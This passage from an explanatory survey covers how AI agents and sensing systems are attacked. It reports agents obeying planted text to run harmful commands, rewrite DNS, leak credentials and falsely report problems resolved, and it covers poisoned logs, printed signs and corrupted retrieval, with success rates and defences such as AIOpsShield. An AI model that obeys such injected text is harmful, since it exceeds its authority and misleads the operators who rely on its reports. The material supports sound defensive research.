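The flood of bad requests also triggers the agent. In the experiments, more than 100 errors within 60 seconds set off an alert, which started the agent's investigation. Some companies instead run their agents on a schedule or in response to support tickets. The attacker can then wait for the next scheduled run or, if the company accepts tickets from outsiders, submit one.

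The SocialNet agent, built on GPT-4o, measured performance in its first four steps and then fetched the web server's log. Text planted in the log attributed the missing-page errors to an outdated server that did not support the current version of SSL, the encryption used for web connections. It recommended adding a new software source and upgrading from it. The agent accepted the diagnosis and the recommended fix. In a real attack, the new source would belong to the attacker, and the upgrade would install the attacker's code.

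The agent also made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and including it in its report. This correct and fairly obscure detail about the company's own system would make the rest of the report look better researched than it is to an engineer reviewing it.

In the 2025 extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues describe how an agent handled a similar alert when there was no attack. It listed the running programs, read the logs and traces, checked the firewall rules and found that a wrong port setting was causing the errors. The agent under attack followed much the same procedure, but one of the records it read already contained a ready-made answer.

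### Why a false explanation works when a command fails

AIOpsDoom failed in every run when the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ordinary prompt injections. They attached the harmful repair to ten standard openings, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions or to play a character without ethical limits. They tried each one three times on SocialNet, with the agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, and in 42.9% it ignored the text and reported an unrelated cause.

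Developers have trained models to resist commands to ignore previous instructions, which would make the agent abandon its task. A false diagnosis planted in a log appears to help with the task, because it supplies the cause and remedy the agent is looking for. The attacker also triggers real errors for the diagnosis to explain. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In reward hacking, an AI system earns a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work, and here the attacker provides the shortcut.

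The explanation doesn't have to be good. An SSL mismatch would normally stop a visitor from connecting before the server could report a missing page. An experienced engineer might notice this and would probably wonder why a record of a failed request contained repair advice.

The ten standard injections are a weak comparison, however, because they differed from the false diagnosis in relevance as well as tone. Several, including one about a delayed order and one about a novel, would suit a chatbot better than a server log. *LogJack* (Harsh Shah, 2026) offers a closer comparison, since all its planted commands concerned cloud administration. GPT-4o resisted a command with a crude "system override" label in all five trials, but ran one that cited a made-up company procedure in all five.

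Prompt-injection detectors also performed poorly. Pasquini and colleagues tested three on AIOpsDoom's planted text. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of it, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Google's detector missed all 32 planted commands and Microsoft's caught one. Both detected the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Shah attributes the misses to developers training these detectors on blunt attacks, and to timestamps, service names and references to company procedures, which make a command look like routine operations text.

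### How often AIOpsDoom succeeded

The main experiment covered three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The agent designs were ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and action, and Flash, which also supervises the workflow and draws on past failures. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

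| Part of the set-up | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet, a social network | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop, an online shop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation, a booking site | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to an older version with known flaws | 93% |
| | Add a malicious software source | 88% |
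| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

The differences between applications came from their logging. In HotelReservation, outsiders could influence only the traces that recorded the addresses of requested pages. Web addresses can't contain spaces and many other characters, so the software replaced these with codes, and the agent often ignored the garbled text. AstronomyShop produced so much clean telemetry that the agent was less likely to see a planted entry.

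A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and found no errors. The 90% success rate measures how often the agent recommended a bad repair. The system would be damaged at the same rate only if the agent, or a second agent, carried out the recommendations without review. If an engineer has to approve the repair, the outcome depends on whether the engineer notices the problem, which the experiment did not measure.

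In a smaller test, the agent inspected the system for faults without an alert prompting it to. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination the researchers considered hardest to attack.

Both models are old. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer because the two models' results differ, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

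### Tests on newer models

Shah's LogJack, from April 2026, tested eight models from seven developers on 42 logs and similar records, 32 with a planted command and ten without. The models had tools for reading the records and running commands, but the test software intercepted the commands before they took effect. Shah tested each model five times on each record, for a total of 160 trials per model with planted commands and 50 without.

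The table shows how often each model issued dangerous commands. A copied command matches the planted command exactly. In the first three columns of results, the prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. In the last column, the prompt instructed the model to report its findings and fix nothing.

| Model | Copied the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Same, with harmless records | Copied the command when told not to fix anything |
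|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0.0% |

The newer models generally did better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro copied commands about as often as the older GPT-4o. Sonnet 4.6 never copied one, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with planted text and in none of the trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably affected it. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret because that model issued dangerous commands about as often when there was no attack. Some of the harmless records described completed repairs,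 to test whether a model would run them again.

Noticing an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 115 of its 160 trials and Opus 4.6 in 128, but both still issued some dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address it would have sent data to, but ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system. Devstral 2 justified one harmful command by saying "The resolution is documented in the logs".

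Telling the models not to fix anything nearly eliminated copied commands for all of them except Llama, but an agent given that instruction can't make repairs. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of actions would be less drastic.

LogJack probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because Shah wrote the commands in advance and did not revise them after seeing how a model responded. The AIOpsDoom attacks used details of the target system and fitted the diagnosis to the alert. They succeeded against GPT-4o far more often than Shah's did, although the two studies also defined success differently.

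### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' words from telemetry before the agent reads it. During setup, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer on the company's system, with a harmless marker in place of the attack text. Any entry containing the marker has a field that outsiders can write to. A language model then writes a template for each of these entries, usually a pattern that separates the outsider's field from the rest. The software tests the template on entries filled with random characters and sends it back to the model if it fails.

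When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsiders' fields with neutral labels. The shop's log entry would become something like this:

`10:15:02 error: page "Page#7" not found, browser: "Browser#3"`

The same input always receives the same label, so the agent can still see that 50 errors involved one page. The original log remains available to human engineers.

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, all of them failed because the false diagnosis never reached the agent. Unlike a detector, AIOpsShield doesn't need to classify text as malicious, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker.

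The test favoured the defence in one respect. The attack and the setup used the same crawler and fuzzer, so the setup was likely to find every entry the attack could reach. A real attacker might find another way in, such as an error that occurs only after an unusual sequence of steps. A software update could also add a new kind of log message after the setup. Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage, since they can read their own source code and add entry points the crawler missed. They acknowledge that the templates may fail on telemetry with no regular structure, and they recommend checking the templates by hand. AIOpsShield also does not protect against false text that arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

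AIOpsShield also depends on the assumption that text from outsiders rarely matters for a diagnosis. To check this, the researchers gave an agent 12 maintenance tasks three times each, without any attack. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But every task involved either a wrong port setting or a missing database user, neither of which depends on what visitors type. If an online shop's checkout crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, AIOpsShield's label would hide the apostrophe from the agent.

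### Poisoning the Watchtower

The assumption fails more seriously in security monitoring, where text written by outsiders is often the evidence. An attempt to break into a database through a web form may show up only in the text the attacker submitted, so replacing that text with a label would hide the attack from the monitoring system. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to also work against security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for intrusions, but AIOpsShield would be much harder to adapt to that setting.

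In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini in this role. The model had no tools and could only advise, so the danger was that it would lead a human analyst to overlook an intrusion. In each experiment, it processed artificial logs that included 120 records of attacks such as database break-ins and password guessing. They added manipulative text to one field of each attack record. The model had to label each record as harmless or malicious, summarize it or recommend a response.

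The comparison covered four kinds of planted text. A direct override told the model to disregard its instructions. False authority was a note, supposedly from a security administrator, approving the entry. Forged structure imitated the end of the log and added a final verdict of "benign". Fake encoding added a prefix to an override to make it look like encoded data.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with a basic prompt and with the strongest protection tested. That protection marked the log fields as untrusted data and restricted the model's output to a few fixed options.

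| Planted text | Labelling | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 9 → 1 |
| False authority | 68 → 33 | 49 → 24 | 34 → 20 |
| Forged structure | 17 → 16 | 96 → 38 | 39 → 10 |
| Fake encoding | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Forged structure adapts log forging to language models. It works because the model infers where an entry ends from how the text looks, which is also why imitation email records work in agent data injection. In one example, the log contained a clear attempt to break into a database, but the model described it as routine traffic.

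The 96% for summaries covers any summary that left out the attack, played it down or ended with a false all-clear. Almost none of these summaries contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that looked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of them. The errors probably weren't due to poor summarizing in general, because the model made none with fake encoding. This suggests that it reported attacks properly when the planted text had no effect.

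Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, protection reduced the attacks' success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but more protection did not always help. In the labelling task, attacks using false authority succeeded 15% of the time when the prompt only marked the fields as untrusted, and 33% when the researchers also restricted the output. Restricting the output cannot change how the model has already interpreted the log.

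These figures come from one small, older model, and such results go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task with a basic prompt, but none succeeded against the real model.

### GhostJacking

Some agents that review security events can also change the systems they watch. The startup Tenet Security demonstrated attacks on such agents, called GhostJacking, at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas on August 9, 2026. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that the talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit". A WAF, or web application firewall, blocks suspicious requests before they reach a website.

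Tenet's main demonstration used the firewall of Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of all web traffic. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block, with planted text in the field for the browser's name. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the text as an imitation of a security scanner's findings. The firewall correctly blocks the request and logs it word for word. When a company's analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent tries to fix the supposed problem by changing the company's DNS records, which direct browsers and mail servers to the company's machines. Web traffic and email can then go to the attacker, while the agent reports the issue as resolved.

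A second demonstration involved Datadog, a monitoring service. Websites that use it often contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors, and anyone who copies the key can submit a false report. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys online. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an agent that read a fake urgent alert ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

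The third used Sentry, an error-tracking service with its own AI agent, Seer. Seer read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Seer had removed the evidence that the advice came from a stranger, so the attacker did not have to forge a trusted source.

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that copied none of the planted commands in LogJack. Tenet most likely succeeded because it tailored its text to the target. SecurityWeek describes how Tenet had one AI session write the attack and another play the target, and used each refusal to learn what wording the target would accept. Shah's commands stayed the same throughout. The tests also differed in that Claude Code adds its own instructions and tools to the model, and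 Shah's headline figure counted only exact copies. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who can practise on it first. If Tenet's rate comes from only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Press coverage has exaggerated how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This appears to be based on the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company is at risk only if it also connects an agent that can read the logs and make changes. SC Media reports that Tenet identified at least 48 organizations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six in the Fortune 500.

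Tenet reported its findings to all three services in June 2026. It says they fixed what they could but cannot fix the underlying weakness from their side. A firewall log that left out the blocked text would be of little use to investigators. Many other security records have the same weakness. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) quotes a list that includes intrusion alerts, fraud alerts, support tickets and the mailboxes to which people forward phishing emails.

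PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) reports that all the GhostJacking attacks took place in controlled tests, with no confirmed use by criminals. PointGuard AI and Tenet both sell protection for agents, so PointGuard's caution runs against its commercial interest.

Tenet's earlier version of the attack, Agentjacking, planted instructions in fake Sentry error reports. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organizations ran Tenet's test code. Sentry responded by filtering out the specific text Tenet had used, but an attacker could evade the filter by rewording the instructions. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. The instruction that worked for most models in LogJack was broader, since it ruled out every repair, including those the planted text recommended.

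## How are sensor readings and position signals spoofed?

Robots, ships and power grids depend on measurements of physical quantities, such as distances, voltages and the arrival times of radio signals. Unlike server logs, these readings seldom contain text from strangers, so an attacker has to falsify either the numbers or the light and radio waves that produce them. Most machines combine many readings into one estimate of their surroundings and check whether the readings agree. Engineers designed these checks to catch broken sensors, and a check can pass when an attacker falsifies several readings together.

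### How false readings can agree

Suppose two meters measure the same quantity and show 100 and 102. The best estimate is the average, 101, and each reading differs from it by 1, a gap called the residual. If an attacker adds 10 to the second meter only, the readings become 100 and 112, the estimate moves to 106 and both residuals grow to 6, which should set off an alarm. If the attacker adds 10 to both meters, the readings become 110 and 112 and the estimate moves to 111, but both residuals are still 1, so the alarm should not go off.

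Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that the same method works on a whole grid. They first described the attack in 2009. A grid's control centre uses meter readings to estimate quantities such as the voltage angles at the grid's junctions, which show how power is flowing. In a common simplified model, the readings are

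z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the unknown quantities, given the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software computes the estimate

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then compares the actual readings with those the estimate implies, and reports bad data if the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

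Now suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some error c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, and the new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

because the inverse cancels the terms that follow it. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones will pass too, however strict the threshold. In the two-meter example, H is a column of two ones, c is 10 and a adds 10 to each meter. The false readings are what the meters would have shown, with the same random errors, if the true quantity had been 10 higher.

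### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know H, which is difficult because it changes whenever a line goes out of service for repairs or after a fault. Power companies normally keep this information in their control centres. The attacker also has to falsify every reading that c affects, either at the meter or on its way to the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded substations.

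But an attacker can succeed with only a few meters, because each reading depends on only a few nearby quantities and an error in one quantity therefore affects few readings. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to give one quantity a specific false value usually needed only ten meters. If the attacker can reach only certain meters, there may be no undetectable attack. Liu and colleagues prove that one always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknown quantities. With two meters and one unknown, this guarantee requires control of both meters.

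These results come from simulations that use a linear approximation of the grid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the attack's effect there. They also expect that experienced operators might notice some of the resulting anomalies. An AI agent making the operators' decisions would need another way to notice them.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

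An attacker who doesn't know how readings depend on one another can replay old ones, which agree with each other because they were once true. Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, did this in an attack that involved no AI. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the method from Stuxnet's code. The software recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges.

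Many accounts wrongly place the replay in Stuxnet's later attack on the centrifuges' speed. That attack instead suspended the controllers' normal program, so any screen displaying the speed would have kept showing the last value. Langner says the actual effect on the plant is unclear.

Stuxnet had to infect the plant's controllers before it could falsify their readings, but an attacker who forges the physical signal doesn't need to break into anything.

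### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civilian GPS signals usually have no encryption or authentication, so a receiver will accept a counterfeit signal that is stronger than the real one. Jamming blocks the satellite signals and makes the receiver lose its position, while a spoofed receiver still appears to work.

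*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) searched for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A program predicted each ship's course and flagged positions more than 5 km from the prediction, positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. It then looked for places where several ships moved implausibly at the same time, to distinguish a transmitter, which affects every receiver in range, from a faulty device, which affects only one ship. It found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing.

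One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions there in January, so other ships' data could have given a warning. Spoofing also affects aircraft. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

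The curvature of the Earth limits a transmitter's range. Raymaker and colleagues calculate that a ground transmitter with its antenna 10 to 100 metres up can reach ships 26 to 64 km away. A transmitter on an aircraft can reach farther.

The method misses false positions within 5 km of the predicted course, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and attacks on a single ship. An attacker could therefore slowly draw one ship off course without being detected, and an error of much less than 5 km can put a ship on a reef. A lower distance threshold would catch smaller shifts but also flag more ordinary errors.

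### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. It does this at many angles to build a point cloud, a set of points that maps its surroundings in three dimensions. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor registers an attacker's laser pulse as a genuine reflection because both arrive through the same physical channel. The timing of the forged pulse determines how far away the false point appears.

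Forging a few lidar points is not enough to make perception software detect a car that isn't there. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes simple replays of forged pulses against Baidu Apollo, a self-driving platform, none of which made its perception software detect an obstacle. A real car about seven metres ahead covered a much wider angle and returned many more points than the researchers could forge.

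Later attackers chose an easier target, the matching of lidar scans to a stored map, which self-driving cars often use to find their position. This matching is less reliable in some places than in others, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents a score that identifies where false points would disturb it most. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical traffic lane, with all three of the popular algorithms tested.

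### Printed signs

Some robots, drones and experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Any writing in front of the camera becomes part of the model's context, so a printed sign can work like an instruction planted in a web page. The camera records the scene correctly, and the error arises when the model interprets the writing.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. They first had another language model propose short phrases and learn from the target model's responses. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour on several images of a scene, keeping those that worked best. The resulting sign could work from viewpoints the attacker had not seen.

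In the landing task, the sign had to make a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one. In the search task, it had to make a police drone mistake a civilian car for a patrol car. The driving tasks involved DriveLM, a research system, and a small robot car with another vehicle in its path. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the attacker's intended answer. For the first three tasks, the images were new to the search program.

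| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Police search | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside its path | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL often made the mistake the attacker wanted even when no sign was present, so its success rates overstate the effect of the attack. In DriveLM, for example, the sign raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better ability to read text.

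They also tested the landing attack in a flight simulator, where the drone's changing height and angle altered its view of the sign. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the safer roof, but a sign labeling the other roof safe diverted the drone in 92% of runs.

The sign was both a false instruction and false evidence about the road. GPT-4o sometimes followed it even when the model's own output identified the danger. In one robot-car test, the output included a warning that driving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

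Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's standing instructions, can test phrases on the same model beforehand and can place a sign in the camera's view. The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance, but appearance also had a large effect. In the landing task, effective phrases in plain, high-contrast colours succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, which rose to 72.8% when the search also chose the colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in DriveLM, which could make an attack less obvious to bystanders.

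Both models are old, and neither had special training for driving or flying, but newer work suggests the problem is not limited to them. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers ten models and reports success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, even when the researchers varied the distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) provides weaker evidence about physical signs, because its researchers gave the sign's text directly to the robots' language models. They call their success rates an upper bound, since a real camera system would misread some signs.

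A sign can also mislead a model without giving an order. In a typographic attack, the model may identify an object by a false printed label instead of by its appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such labels reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested three defences on a sorting robot: a warning in the prompt, a second verification step and software that masks text in the camera image. These simple defences substantially reduced the risk, but with trade-offs. Masking may suit a robot that sorts objects by shape, but a car has to read road signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car may also need to obey a stranger directing traffic around roadworks. They propose that robots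 judge whether an instruction makes sense in the physical situation, but did not test any defence.

### Comparing independent sensors

A sensor that the attacker can't reach may reveal an attack on the others, but it doesn't necessarily show which readings are false. Suppose a third meter joins the two in the earlier example and correctly shows 101 while the attacker makes the others show 110 and 112. The disagreement is large enough to notice, but the correct reading is the furthest from the average of about 107.7. Some standard methods discard the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave the attacker's two meters and an estimate of 111. To avoid this, the system has to consider which sensors are hardest to falsify instead of trusting the majority.

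Sensors that seem independent may also share a weakness. Many receivers can compare GPS with three other satellite systems: Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports measurements from a research vessel near the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. In every major episode, the interference forged GPS signals and jammed the other three systems at the same time. The researchers explain in comments quoted by Maritime Executive (2025) that this prevents the receiver from comparing the systems and forces it to rely on the forged signal. Their report recommends checking positions against radar and visual bearings, which do not come from satellites. An automated navigator could also treat the simultaneous loss of three systems as a reason to distrust the fourth.

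A vehicle can detect spoofing by comparing its readings with those of nearby vehicles, if the attack reaches only one of them. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), simulated cars compared lidar scans with their neighbours. This exposed false obstacles because an attacker can usually aim at only one car at a time. The method would work poorly for GPS, since one transmitter can mislead every ship in the area.

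A second sensor can protect against spoofing only if it also influences the decision. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how forged lidar signals that hide an obstacle can lead to a collision. One condition is that lidar dominates sensor fusion, the step in which software combines the sensors' results. A camera may then detect the obstacle without preventing the crash.

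A second camera would not have helped the robot car in the CHAI tests, because both cameras would have captured the same physical sign. A distance sensor could have confirmed the obstacle, but GPT-4o had already detected it and still output a command to proceed. The sensor would protect the car only if it could apply the brakes regardless of the model's output. It would not help the police drone, because a distance sensor can't distinguish a patrol car from a civilian car with a false label.

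## How are knowledge bases corrupted, and what part do embeddings play?

A knowledge base is a collection of documents or facts that an agent searches while it works, such as the online shop's operations manual. An attacker corrupts it by adding or editing material so that the agent's search returns a false passage. An attacker who can only contribute text must write text that the search ranks highly, but one who can change the stored embeddings can make the search return almost any text.

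### How retrieval works

Before an agent can search the manual, the software cuts each document into chunks, often of about 100 words. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, or vector, of several hundred numbers, which the software stores in a vector database. To find the chunks closest to a question, the software commonly uses cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

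Here q is the question's vector, d is a chunk's vector, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The dot product, q · d, is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software passes the k chunks with the highest scores to the model, which uses them to answer. Most of the experiments below use a k of five or ten.

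Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the agent's question about the database's memory limit had the vector (1, 0). The manual's genuine passage is at (0.8, 0.6) and a planted passage is at (0.96, 0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the score is simply the dot product:

genuine passage: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80

planted passage: 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96

The planted passage ranks first. The calculation does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. A forger also has an advantage over the manual's author, who had to cover a whole subject, because the forger can write for a single question.

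With k = 5, one planted passage leaves room for four genuine ones. But if the attacker plants five passages that all score above 0.80, those passages fill all five places. The genuine passage ranks sixth and never reaches the model, so the retrieved text contains no contradiction for the model to detect.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment with this arrangement, says that a planted text must be among the k texts that the software retrieves and must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the context. These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer.

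Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. The first was the question itself, since no other text would match it more closely. The second was a short passage, written by a language model, that presented the wrong answer as fact. On one dataset, the question alone changed 3% of answers. The false passage alone changed only 69%, because the software retrieved only about half of the planted texts. The two parts together changed 97%.

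The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three public datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each question, they added five planted texts to the matching collection. The three collections held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, respectively. The attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time across eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2. It did about as well against a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A large collection offers little protection because a planted text has to outrank only the few passages closest to the question.

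In this version of the attack, the attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model or the retrieval software, but knew the target question and could add five texts for it. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the planted texts could make up everything it retrieved. The attack succeeded less often when the researchers planted fewer texts or retrieved more than five. The models date from 2023 or earlier.

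### One planted passage and newer models

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, argues that filling five places with five planted texts tests whether a model follows documents an attacker controls, not whether it can weigh conflicting evidence. Later attacks use a single text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack whose planted text describes the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information.

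*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) compared five kinds of planted passage on eight models, with one planted passage per question and k = 5. The comparison used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The table gives the attack success rate, as a percentage, for 100 questions from Natural Questions.

| Model | Bare false statement (PoisonedRAG) | Invented expert citations | "Outdated sources" story (CorruptRAG) | Explicit denial of the right answer | Direct injection |
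|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 87 | 77 | 89 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 83 | 66 | 88 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 73 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 51 | 44 | 55 | 41 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 65 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 60 | 82 | 69 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 38 | 76 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

A bare false statement misled most models about half the time, and a passage that also explained away the correct answer usually misled them more often. One such passage gave the number of episodes in a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* as 24 instead of 23, and attributed the lower figure to earlier summaries that had counted a two-part finale as one episode. When the researchers removed the part that explained away the correct answer from passages like this, average attack success on four models fell from 79.0% to 58.5%.

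Developers can't simply train a model to dismiss such corrections, because a model that always preferred its own memory would also reject true updates.

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 against every attack in the table, but GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, CorruptRAG still succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-5.5. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) also reports large differences between models, from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, although its percentages are consistent with only 15 cases per model.

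Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. Korn used a stricter test, which excluded responses that gave the correct answer, and still found that CorruptRAG succeeded 81.9% of the time with GPT-5 mini. This is close to the 83% in the table, so the looser count probably doesn't explain the high rate for that model. The looser count could matter more for a model that often discusses contradictions in its sources.

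Models can sometimes reject a false passage by drawing on their own knowledge. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested security agents on knowledge bases containing false write-ups of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that Opus 4 had accepted, and when an attack failed, the agent had often retrieved the false claim but rejected it after reasoning about it. Other claims misled newer models too. General knowledge also doesn't help a model check private facts, such as the memory limit of one shop's database. Tests based on public trivia, such as the number of episodes in a television series, may therefore understate the danger to a company's internal manual.

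### Chunking and reranking

These experiments still make the attacker's job easier than many real systems would. Chunking can cut a planted document in two, separating the copied question from the false answer. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and rescores it. Running the reranker on millions of passages would take too long, so it scores only the top results of the embedding search, perhaps a hundred.

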